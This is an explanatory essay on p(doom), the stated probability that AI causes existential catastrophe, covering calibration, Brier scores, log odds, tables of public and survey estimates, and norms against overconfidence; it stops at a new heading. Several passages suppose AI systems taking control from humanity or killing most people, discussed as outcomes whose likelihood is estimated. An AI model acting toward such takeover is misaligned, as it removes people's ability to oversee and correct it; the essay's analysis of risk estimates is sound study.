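# Calibration norms and the pull toward middle estimates of AI catastrophe

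## What is p(doom), and when is such a number well calibrated?

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. AI researchers, executives and commentators give these figures in interviews, podcasts and posts, but they differ on what counts as doom and the date by which it would have to happen.

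Several of the best-known estimates are close together. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks, gives 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25 percent chance that things go very badly, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Yet nobody knows how to measure this probability. When a CBS interviewer asked Hinton for a number in March 2023, he said "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, 2023). By August 2026 he was giving CNN a range of 10 to 20 percent while calling any such estimate a wild guess, Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

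Estimates of p(doom) range from zero to above 99 percent, but many prominent people guess between 10 and 20 percent, the middle range of the debate. This clustering is odd because wild guesses ought to be more spread out.

The term is older than the public argument. The programmer Tim Tyler used it in May 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. Tyler asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected that alarm was a good way to get attention. For more than a decade the word stayed an in-joke among forum regulars and AI researchers. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and Hinton left Google and began to warn about the technology. That December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described the term as "apparently sweeping the tech world". A much larger public met it in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning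 from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Hubinger's figure came in a message backing it. Axios explained that a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while almost nobody outside would accept a 10 percent risk from a plane or a drug.

### One term, several questions

Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 percent refers to different events in different sources. Axios reports it as the chance that AI causes human extinction. In an interview quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton gave the same range for the chance that AI systems take control away from people, without naming a date. A takeover might kill everyone, or it might leave most people alive under the rule of machines, so the chance of a takeover should be higher than the chance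 of extinction by takeover, perhaps much higher.

Philosophers have long distinguished extinction from existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects a definition that equates them, partly because humanity will eventually go extinct whatever happens. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* defines existential catastrophe more broadly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a permanent dictatorship or an unrecoverable collapse. *taboo p doom*, a LessWrong post, argues that people should start with quite different probabilities for extinction and disempowerment, before looking at any particular evidence, but often talk as if there were only one starting probability.

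The same people can give very different estimates when the question is worded differently. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and practised forecasters estimated the chances of several kinds of disaster. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median answers of about thirty AI experts. They put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year span before 2100 at 12 percent. Their median for AI-caused extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000, was 3 percent by 2100 and 0.02 percent by 2030. The panel's estimate therefore falls inside the middle range or far below it, depending on which question is reported.

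The conditions attached to a forecast also affect the number. In its later survey series, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute again asked experts about the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert answer of 10 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. Two people could agree on both numbers and still announce very different p(doom)s if one expects rapid progress and the other slow.

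The word "catastrophe" can cover events much milder than doom. In a study by two research groups at MIT, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to turn catastrophic within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy would each qualify as catastrophic, so the panel's answers are not middle estimates of doom.

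One person's p(doom) can vary widely depending on which outcome counts as doom. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, gave an 11 percent chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover, a 22 percent chance that AI takes over at all, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Newspapers have credited Christiano with both 10 to 20 percent and 50 percent. Christiano also warned that the numbers change from day to day and should be treated as having half a significant figure.

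### Calibration, overconfidence and the Brier score

When people call a p(doom) reckless or sensible, they usually borrow terms from forecasting, where those terms have exact meanings. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often such events happen, over many forecasts. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, have each made 120 predictions about things like elections and prices.

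| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Anna: events that happened | Ben: events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 (10%) | 12 (24%) |
| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 36 (72%) |

Anna is perfectly calibrated. Ben is overconfident, meaning he states probabilities nearer to 0 or 1 than his record supports. He should have said about 24 percent when he said 10, and about 72 percent when he said 90. Overconfidence in this sense has nothing to do with pessimism or optimism, and a forecaster who says that something almost certainly won't happen can be overconfident too.

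Good calibration doesn't make forecasts useful. Half of Anna's 120 events took place, so a forecaster who answered 50 percent to every one of her questions would also be perfectly calibrated, but the answers would be useless. The Brier score separates the two forecasters. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If a forecaster gives rain a 20 percent chance, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the day stays dry and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it rains. Averaged over all their forecasts, Anna scores 0.117 and Ben 0.223, while a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Ben would have scored 0.202 if he had said 24 percent instead of 10 and 72 percent instead of 90, so overconfidence lost him a little under half of the lead he could have had over the forecaster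 who always says 50 percent.

### Where the middle lies

The Brier score treats 1 percent and 10 percent as close together. That is misleading for rare catastrophes, since the second probability is ten times the first, and many forecasters prefer to think in odds. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio.

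| Probability | Odds | Log odds (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

Distances on the log-odds scale correspond to amounts of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by how many times more likely that evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Moving from 10 to 20 percent takes a factor of 2.25, while moving from 1 to 10 percent takes a factor of 11, which is about three times as far in log odds. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives a figure of zero, which is infinitely far down the scale, so no finite amount of evidence could move a consistent reasoner away from it.

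An estimate of 10 to 20 percent is in the middle of the positions people take, though it is well below 50 percent, the midpoint of both scales. Those who put the risk under 1 percent include most of the forecasters with the best past records in the XPT, while people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it above 95 percent. Halfway between 1 percent and 80 percent, in log odds, is about 17 percent. The result depends on the endpoints, since halfway between 0.01 percent and 99.99 percent is 50 percent. Someone at 15 percent therefore sees estimates on both sides that look extreme, and any pull toward the middle range would have to raise low estimates as well as lower high ones.

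### Why nobody can score a p(doom)

Anna earned her reputation over 120 outcomes, but a p(doom) concerns only one. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that when good forecasters give a ceasefire a 17 percent chance, their number is worth hearing because they have said 17 percent about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17 percent of those happened. Calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole habit of judgement, so a single number can't be well or badly calibrated. For an unprecedented event, there are no similar predictions to check that habit against.

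The usual way to test vague expert forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tied each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waited for the outcome. The economist Tim Harford (2026) writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is the death of all humans. If that prediction came true, nobody would be left to score it. The problem is less severe for a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, because plenty of people would survive to check the forecasts.

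Cosmos Institute goes further and holds that no outcome could show a p(doom) of 30 percent to be wrong. That is a little too strong for an estimate with a date. Suppose humanity survives to 2036. A forecaster who had given extinction by then a 1 percent chance gave survival 99 percent, and one who had said 10 percent gave it 90. Survival favours the first forecaster over the second by a factor of only 1.1, but over someone who had said 95 percent by a factor of about 20. Surviving past a deadline can therefore count heavily against very high estimates, but it barely distinguishes 1 percent from 10, and it can never favour a higher estimate over a lower one, even if the higher one was justified. Estimates without a date can't be tested even in this limited way.

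Listeners have to judge by something else, such as the speaker's record on other questions. The superforecasters in the XPT, who had top results in past tournaments, have such a record, but they built it mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Hadshar cautions that there is limited evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects like AI or to distant dates.

People also judge an estimate by how closely it matches other people's estimates. The XPT did this formally. For questions that would resolve after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. The people who did best at this also tended to give lower risks. That might mean that they have better judgment in general. Hadshar points to another possibility, which is that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting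 one another, and they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Informal versions of the same test are common. In an interview quoted by Fortune, Hinton felt obliged to apologise for giving the same number as Musk.

That leaves most audiences to judge the speaker's manner, such as whether they offer a range, admit to guessing, or quote a figure like 99.999 percent. Calling Ben overconfident is a finding about his record, but calling someone overconfident for a p(doom) of 0.1 or 95 percent can only be an opinion that the evidence doesn't support so extreme a number, so the critic has to argue about the evidence.

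### One's own view and everyone else's

Even a carefully defined p(doom) can be either an independent impression, which is the probability a person gives from their own reasoning before weighing other people's views, or an all-things-considered estimate, which they give after weighing those views. Hinton made this distinction in June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. His own view was that the risk is above 50 percent, and he arrived at the 10 to 20 percent figure by taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

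A person's estimate from their own reasoning can be much higher or lower than the estimate they reach after weighing other people's views. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning gives 50 percent, respected colleagues say 5 percent, and the researcher averages the two in log odds, which gives about 19 percent. A sceptic who starts at 1 percent and gives equal weight to colleagues at 50 percent ends near 9 percent. Both now report moderate numbers, though neither finds a moderate number convincing on the arguments alone, and someone who hears only the final figures can't tell where each started.

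If estimates do cluster near 10 to 20 percent, four explanations could account for it. People may be honestly uncertain, finding the arguments for danger plausible but not convincing, and believe a number in that range. They may be signalling, choosing a figure partly to look concerned without looking like cranks. They may be influenced by other people's numbers, because they defer to colleagues they respect, stay near a figure they have just heard, or want to avoid standing out. Or the question itself may shape their answers through the event it names, the deadline it sets and the reply format it requires.

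## Do stated estimates really gather between 10 and 20 percent?

Similar numbers from a few famous people don't show that estimates cluster, because journalists may quote those people for having such numbers. The table lists the latest public figures from ten people who come up often in the debate. A floor, such as "over 10 percent", rules out only lower values, and a ceiling rules out only higher ones.

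| Person | Figure | Event | Deadline | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | none | April 2024 | ceiling |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | 10 years | September 2026 | floor |
| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction | none | September 2026 | floor |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | coming decades | October 2026 | range |
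| Elon Musk | up to 20% | catastrophe, not defined | none | undated | top of a range |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | September 2025 | single value |
| Alex Turner | about 33% | AI kills humanity | 10 years | October 2026 | single value |
| Dan Hendrycks | over 80% | doom, not defined | none | December 2023 | floor |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | doom, not defined | none | undated | floor |
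| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | doom, not defined | 100 years | undated | single value |

Only Hinton's and Musk's estimates stay between 10 and 20 percent. Amodei's is a little above that range. Hubinger and Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, have said only that theirs are 10 percent or higher. Turner, who used to work at DeepMind, puts the chance at one in three. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a figure far above the range, as do Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gives one far below the range.

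### How firm the famous figures are

Hinton's estimate is probably the most quoted, and he gave two conflicting versions of it within six weeks in the autumn of 2026. On 9 September he told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that 10 percent seemed a fairly reasonable estimate, that it would be silly to say 1 percent, and that nobody knew how to work it out, according to *AI教父”辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In October he told The Guardian that the chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades was 10 to 20 percent. On 21 October the Spanish newspaper El País published an interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, whose headline has Hinton putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1 percent.

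The gap could be due to a misquotation, or to the figures referring to different events or deadlines. A table using the El País figure for Hinton would place him among the sceptics, while one using The Guardian's would make him the leading example of a middle estimate.

Hinton has also explained his purpose in giving the number. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research. Hinton answered in the Guardian interview that he wasn't predicting anything, and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. If someone told you that a car had a 10 percent chance of rolling over, he said, you wouldn't get in. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports both remarks. Figures of 10 percent and 30 percent convey that warning equally well, so it would be a mistake to read much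 into the exact figure.

Amodei's estimate is similarly imprecise. He told Axios 25 percent, which is above the 10 to 20 percent range, but Scribner gives his estimate as 10 to 25 percent, most of which is inside it. The event he is estimating, things going really, really badly, is also vague. It could leave nearly everyone alive, so his number can't be compared with Hubinger's, which is for the death of every human within ten years.

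Turner has given much the same estimate for two different events. In an essay for The Guardian on 14 September 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, without giving a deadline in that passage. On 23 October, at a summit in India, he gave one in three as the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* reports both statements and says Turner called the estimate an intuitive judgement drawn from his experience in AI safety. If AI could kill humanity only by taking over, the two figures would match exactly only if every takeover happened within ten years and killed everyone. More likely, Turner has a general sense that the danger is about one in three and gives that figure however the question is framed.

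LeCun's low figure is no firmer than the others. He put the chance below 0.01 percent and remarked that AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. He has since said that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Scribner quotes him. This is a much weaker claim, because someone who gives nuclear holocaust a 5 percent chance this century could agree with it and still put AI doom at 1 percent, a hundred times LeCun's earlier ceiling.

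### A floor is not an estimate

Hubinger and Nanda have both used the number 10, but neither has said that the risk is 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is 60 percent can truthfully say it is "over 10 percent". Hinton could say the same of both his independent impression, which is above 50 percent, and his all-things-considered estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

People nevertheless tend to repeat floors as if they were point estimates. Axios presented Hubinger's position as one that Hinton, Musk and others had echoed for years, although a floor of 10 percent within a decade is compatible with a much more alarming view than theirs. Three days after Hubinger's post, 凤凰网 headlined its account of the *Newsnight* interview with a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity. The article credited the figure of over 10 percent to Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Hubinger was backing,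 and said Hinton broadly agreed with it. Someone who read both articles could conclude that three people had independently estimated 10 percent, when Hubinger had given a floor, Hinton had called 10 percent reasonable, and Coxon had been credited with someone else's number.

Floors might gather at 10 percent even if beliefs don't. Nanda gave his figure of at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit that was collecting testimony from people inside the AI companies, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. If 10 percent is already intolerable, a speaker who wants to argue for caution gains little by giving a higher number and would also have to defend it. Speakers whose real estimates are 12, 30 and 70 percent could therefore all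 give the same floor.

### A longer list

Ten people are too few to show much of a pattern. Published estimates from 39 public figures, including executives, researchers, journalists and a few podcasters, are distributed as follows.

| Where the figure falls | People |
|---|---|
| Below 10%, or a range that ends at 10% | 9 |
| Entirely between 10% and 20% | 7 |
| A range partly inside the middle range and partly outside | 7 |
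| 50% or higher | 13 |
| Only a low floor, such as "above zero" or "over 10%" | 3 |

Fewer than one in five estimates stay between 10 and 20 percent, and nearly twice as many are at 50 percent or higher. The seven people in that range are Hinton and Musk; the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, at 20 percent; Lina Khan, the former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, at about 15; Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, at 12; and the philosopher Toby Ord and the podcaster Lex Fridman, at 10 each.

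Estimates still cluster between 10 and 20 percent. Seven of the 39 people fall in that range, which is a lot for a band only ten points wide, and only the 0 to 10 percent band holds more. Nobody gives a figure that falls wholly between 20 and 50 percent. Three people give exactly 50 percent, and ten give figures between 70 percent and near certainty. So the public debate has many low and middling estimates, a group of very high ones, and few in between. Turner's estimate of one in three is unusual because it falls between the two groups.

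Ten percent also comes up far more often than any other number. Eleven of the 39 people give it as their estimate or as one end of their range. It is Ord's and Fridman's estimate, the low end of Hinton's range, and the high end of the 0 to 10 percent range given by Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. It is a natural number to settle on whether people start from a higher or a lower one, and that alone could make their estimates look more alike than they are.

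Lists like this mix estimates that aren't directly comparable. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gives 50 percent, but only if someone builds superintelligence. The figure of 5 to 50 percent for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, comes from a question-and-answer session in 2011. Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns readers to be careful with direct comparisons because the conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary. The chart, a companion to William Leiss and Richard Smith's book on AI and extinction, groups people by whether they think outside control of AI can work, which is probably a better guide to what they disagree about than the percentages.

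### What larger groups say

Surveys avoid some of these problems because everyone in a group gets the same question. Their medians, the middle answers when each group's answers are put in order, vary widely.

| Group | Date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Authors at leading AI conferences and journals | autumn 2023 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
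| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI-caused death of over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | the same, by 2050 | 2% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | the same, by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | the same, by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

The first group answered a poll before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival. Their median is above the middle range. The middle half gave answers between 14 and 50 percent, nine of the 59 answered 70 percent or more, and the most common answers were from 20 to 29 percent. Some respondents said their estimates mostly reflected the chance of disempowerment. One put extinction alone below 10 percent but saw a significant chance that humans permanently lose power, and added that such a future might not be bad.

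An older poll of safety researchers had similar results. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, from 2021, reports answers from people at organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to two questions about AI destroying much of the future's value. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent, so specialists who work on the problem full-time mostly give estimates at or above the top of the middle range.

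AI researchers as a whole give lower estimates. In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate for the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years was 5 percent, and the mean was 14.4 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave a chance of at least 10 percent.

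Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized that survey and linked it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The movement's critics say such speculation distracts from existing harms of AI, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Even if it does, the researchers surveyed may have reported their beliefs accurately. A more serious concern is that the wording of the questions may have produced the numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the survey asked everyone who finished it about outcomes similar to extinction in two different ways, across four versions of the question. The median was 5 percent for most versions and 10 percent for one.

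This is good evidence that the result isn't a fluke of phrasing, but it can't show how much the topic itself mattered, since every version raised something like extinction. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a separate survey, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most. Existential threat was not prominent in their replies. The two results are compatible, because a person can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and worry more about something more likely or more immediate. Together, they suggest that many researchers who will state a p(doom) when asked would not have raised the subject themselves.

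### The LEAP estimates

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated expert survey, defines catastrophe more precisely than most people who state a p(doom). In its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. With no assumption about the pace of AI progress, the median expert gave 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050.

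The experts also gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 0.08 percent by 2030 and 1 percent by 2050 for the slow scenario, and 1 percent and 5 percent for the rapid one. The median reaches 10 percent only with rapid progress and a deadline of 2100. Under the same assumptions, the median expert gave 15 percent for a catastrophe of that size from any cause, including wars and pandemics.

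People who state a high p(doom) usually expect rapid progress, so the fairer comparison is with LEAP estimates that assume it. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Hubinger's deadline of 2036 falls between two of the survey's dates, so a typical LEAP expert who was sure of rapid progress would give between 1 and 5 percent for the death of a tenth of humanity by then. Hubinger gives over 10 percent for the death of everyone. Extinction would also count as the death of a tenth of humanity, at least if it happened quickly enough to meet the survey's five-year condition, so it can't be the likelier of the two. The real disagreement is therefore larger than the two figures suggest.

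LEAP's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and members of the public gave 35 percent. But the experts doubt that an accident or attack would grow into a global catastrophe, and some wrote that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws first.

The probabilities in the study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland fall close to the 10 to 20 percent range. Its 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. The figures in a chart in Scribner's article range from 12.8 percent for false information to 21 percent for cyberattacks and weapons and 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities. But the study set a far lower threshold for catastrophe than p(doom) does, and false information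 is unlikely to kill everyone. Because the chart appears in an article about how AI could kill us all, a hurried reader could easily mistake its figures for estimates of p(doom).

Researchers' views on policy are even harder to turn into probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent might well agree, since a 2 percent chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Someone who puts it at 20 percent might disagree because less careful developers would carry on.

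### When the average is in the middle and the people aren't

The mean of 14.4 percent in the 2023 survey is in the centre of the middle range, and a reader could take it to show that AI researchers typically believe something like 14 percent. They may believe nothing of the kind. Suppose that ten researchers give these answers:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 50 and 70 percent.

The answers add up to 144, so the mean is 14.4 percent. The median is 5 percent. Both match the real survey, yet none of the ten researchers gave an estimate between 10 and 20 percent. Eight think the risk is 5 percent or less, and two think it is 50 percent or more. Those two contribute 120 of the 144 points, and without them the mean would be 3 percent.

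The real answers were less lopsided, because roughly four in ten researchers gave at least 10 percent. A rough calculation still shows a long tail. If 60 percent of respondents averaged 3 percent, they contribute 1.8 points to the mean, and the other 40 percent must have averaged about 31 percent to contribute the remaining 12.6 points. Some of that group probably said 10 or 20 percent, but enough said much more to pull its average well above that range.

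The mean is still useful. Averaging the probabilities is a sensible way to estimate the risk for someone who has no idea which researcher to trust. If each of the ten invented researchers is equally likely to be the one who has it right, the chance of catastrophe is exactly 14.4 percent. But a claim that estimates gather somewhere is about what researchers believe, and the median comes closer to describing that.

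The difference also matters for people who defer to others. A commentator with no strong view who averages the field's answers as percentages will get about 14 percent and sincerely report that as their estimate. If enough commentators did this, public estimates would cluster near 14 percent even though the researchers' own estimates did not.

### Who gets asked, listed and quoted

The safety leaders and the AI authors answered almost the same question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment over the next century or so, and their medians differ by a factor of five. The result therefore depends heavily on who is asked. People take up work on AI safety partly because they are already worried, and those who expect advanced AI to arrive late, or never, rarely attend a summit on existential security. One critic of the summit poll complained that the organisers had invited people partly for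 sharing a particular outlook, and an organiser replied that this was fair for an event about existential risk. Researchers in the wider field have less of this bias, but many have spent little time on the question.

Lists of p(doom)s include only people who have given a number, or something that can be turned into one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's, appear simply as "above zero". The lists leave out most people who think the idea of AI catastrophe is silly, along with those who are worried but refuse to guess. Researchers like those in the UCL survey, who worry mainly about other things, have no reason to publish a figure. If many of them would say 1 percent when asked, the lists make low estimates look rarer than they are.

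The press also filters which estimates people hear. It will report that an AI executive puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five, but usually not that one puts it at one in ten thousand. In September 2026 Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered nine experts who were warning that AI could kill everyone soon, and Palisade Research was recording insiders who had worries to share. Neither was trying to take a representative sample.

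Very high estimates may be rare for a different reason, at least inside the AI companies. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a technology will kill everyone probably won't apply to build it, and an employee who becomes that sure may quit. Among people who currently work at the leading companies, Mann gives 0 to 10 percent, Amodei 25, and Hubinger and Nanda at least 10 each. Among those who have left, Turner gives one in three, Irving 50 percent if superintelligence comes, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, 70 to 80 percent, and David Duvenaud, who once led a safety team at Anthropic, 85 percent. The stated figures are higher among those who left, but they come from only eight people, cover different events, and include two that are only minimums. People's reasons for leaving also vary. Turner, for example, said that he left over a Pentagon contract.

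If the filters work this way, they could produce a cluster without anyone shading their estimate or copying someone else's. Low estimates would go unreported, and few company insiders would hold very high ones. The remaining estimates would come from well-known people who are worried enough to be quoted but not enough to leave their companies.

Another possible explanation is that people at the companies understate their estimates in public. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If so, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than signed statements. A commenter on the 2021 survey of safety researchers found that the evidence didn't fit this prediction, because three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced notably lower estimates than that one. The comparison is weak, because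 the earlier surveys asked different groups somewhat different questions. A proper test would ask the same people the same question both publicly and anonymously.

The cluster that needs explaining is therefore much smaller than headlines suggest. It consists mainly of prominent people who worry publicly about AI, many of whom helped build it, and who are usually answering a loose question with no date. Even in that group, estimates cluster more tightly at 10 percent than across the range from 10 to 20, and some are only lower bounds, so the actual estimates could be much higher. Safety specialists give a higher median estimate, about 25 percent for extinction or disempowerment by 2100. The typical published AI researcher gives 5 percent, and the typical LEAP expert gives 10 percent only for a less severe catastrophe, with a distant deadline and rapid AI progress.

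## Do rules against overconfidence push estimates toward the middle?

Discussion of p(doom) developed on LessWrong, where members treat overconfidence as a serious fault. If people avoid extreme numbers to follow that norm, estimates could cluster in the middle even though few people find a middle number convincing. Whether this happens depends on what the norm forbids and on what people stand to gain or lose by stating a number.

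### What the rules forbid

Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments are the most practical version of the norm. His Good Judgment Project asked questions with checkable answers, such as whether a ruler would fall from power, and scored every forecast. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, the project's best method put 86.2 percent of its daily forecasts on the right side of 50 percent, across 200 questions. Forecasters who stayed near the middle out of caution would have scored poorly. Tetlock's team improved its crowd forecasts by moving the average further from 50 percent. The tournaments taught people to match their confidence to the evidence, which often means being more confident.

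Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Infinite Certainty* (2008) argues that someone who claims 99.99 percent confidence should be able to make 10,000 independent statements, each with the same confidence, and be wrong about once. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could do this, even with statements like "53 is a prime number". A companion essay, *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, uses log odds to argue that nobody is entitled to 0 or 100 percent confidence, because no finite amount of evidence is enough to reach either. Getting from 99.99 to 99.999 percent takes as much evidence as getting from 50 to 91 percent.

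Neither essay objects to an estimate of 95 percent, since someone who gives it need only be right about 19 such claims in 20. Yudkowsky's own p(doom) is higher than that. He deliberately left the experiments on calibration out of *Infinite Certainty* because he had seen people use them to dismiss the confidence of anyone they disagreed with, then forget them when considering their own opinions.

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), the blogger Scott Alexander proposed a way to correct extreme estimates. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody should be that confident, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in a billion.

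The same correction affects sceptics and pessimists about AI very differently. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the chance of doom at 0.01 percent, is 90 percent sure the argument is sound, and would say 20 percent without it. Their overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2 percent, which is 200 times the argument's figure. A pessimist with an argument for 99 percent, the same confidence in it, and the same 20 percent fallback should say about 91 percent, a drop of 8 points.

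Alexander later used a similar argument against people who gave human-level AI this century a one in a million chance. He calculated that a million such predictions would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*, and that only one of the predictions could be wrong. He cited experiments in which people who claimed a one in a million chance of error were wrong about 5 percent of the time. But he accepted that some tiny probabilities are fine. Anyone who knows how many lottery tickets there are can say that a particular ticket holder won't win. A sceptic who thinks doom is one narrow outcome among a vast number could argue the same way, and the critic would then have to show why AI is unlike a lottery.

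The experiments are also open to dispute. Dorst, in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, describes a test that asked 200 people which of two American cities was larger. Their average confidence was 75 percent, but they got only 45 percent right. Dorst argues that such results are hard to interpret because random guessing would have got 50 percent right. The questions must therefore have been unusually misleading, and a sensible person could do badly on them without being overconfident in general.

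Duncan Sabien's *Overconfidence is deceit* treats the norm against overconfidence as a moral one. One critic agreed that overconfidence is similar to saying false things, but thought society should be able to withstand falsehoods without making speakers responsible for preventing them. An accusation of deceit hurts more than a bad score, so a moral norm might put more pressure on people to moderate their estimates. But it should also rule out false modesty, because someone who believes a catastrophe is 80 percent likely and says 20 percent has badly misled their listeners.

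Read literally, these texts would rule out only a few well-known estimates of p(doom). Marc Andreessen's estimate of zero breaks Yudkowsky's rule, while Yann LeCun's of under 0.01 percent and Roman Yampolskiy's of 99.99 percent would need extraordinarily good arguments. Most other public estimates are between 1 and 99 percent, a range in which the norm restricts estimates little.

### Does 99 percent need a special argument?

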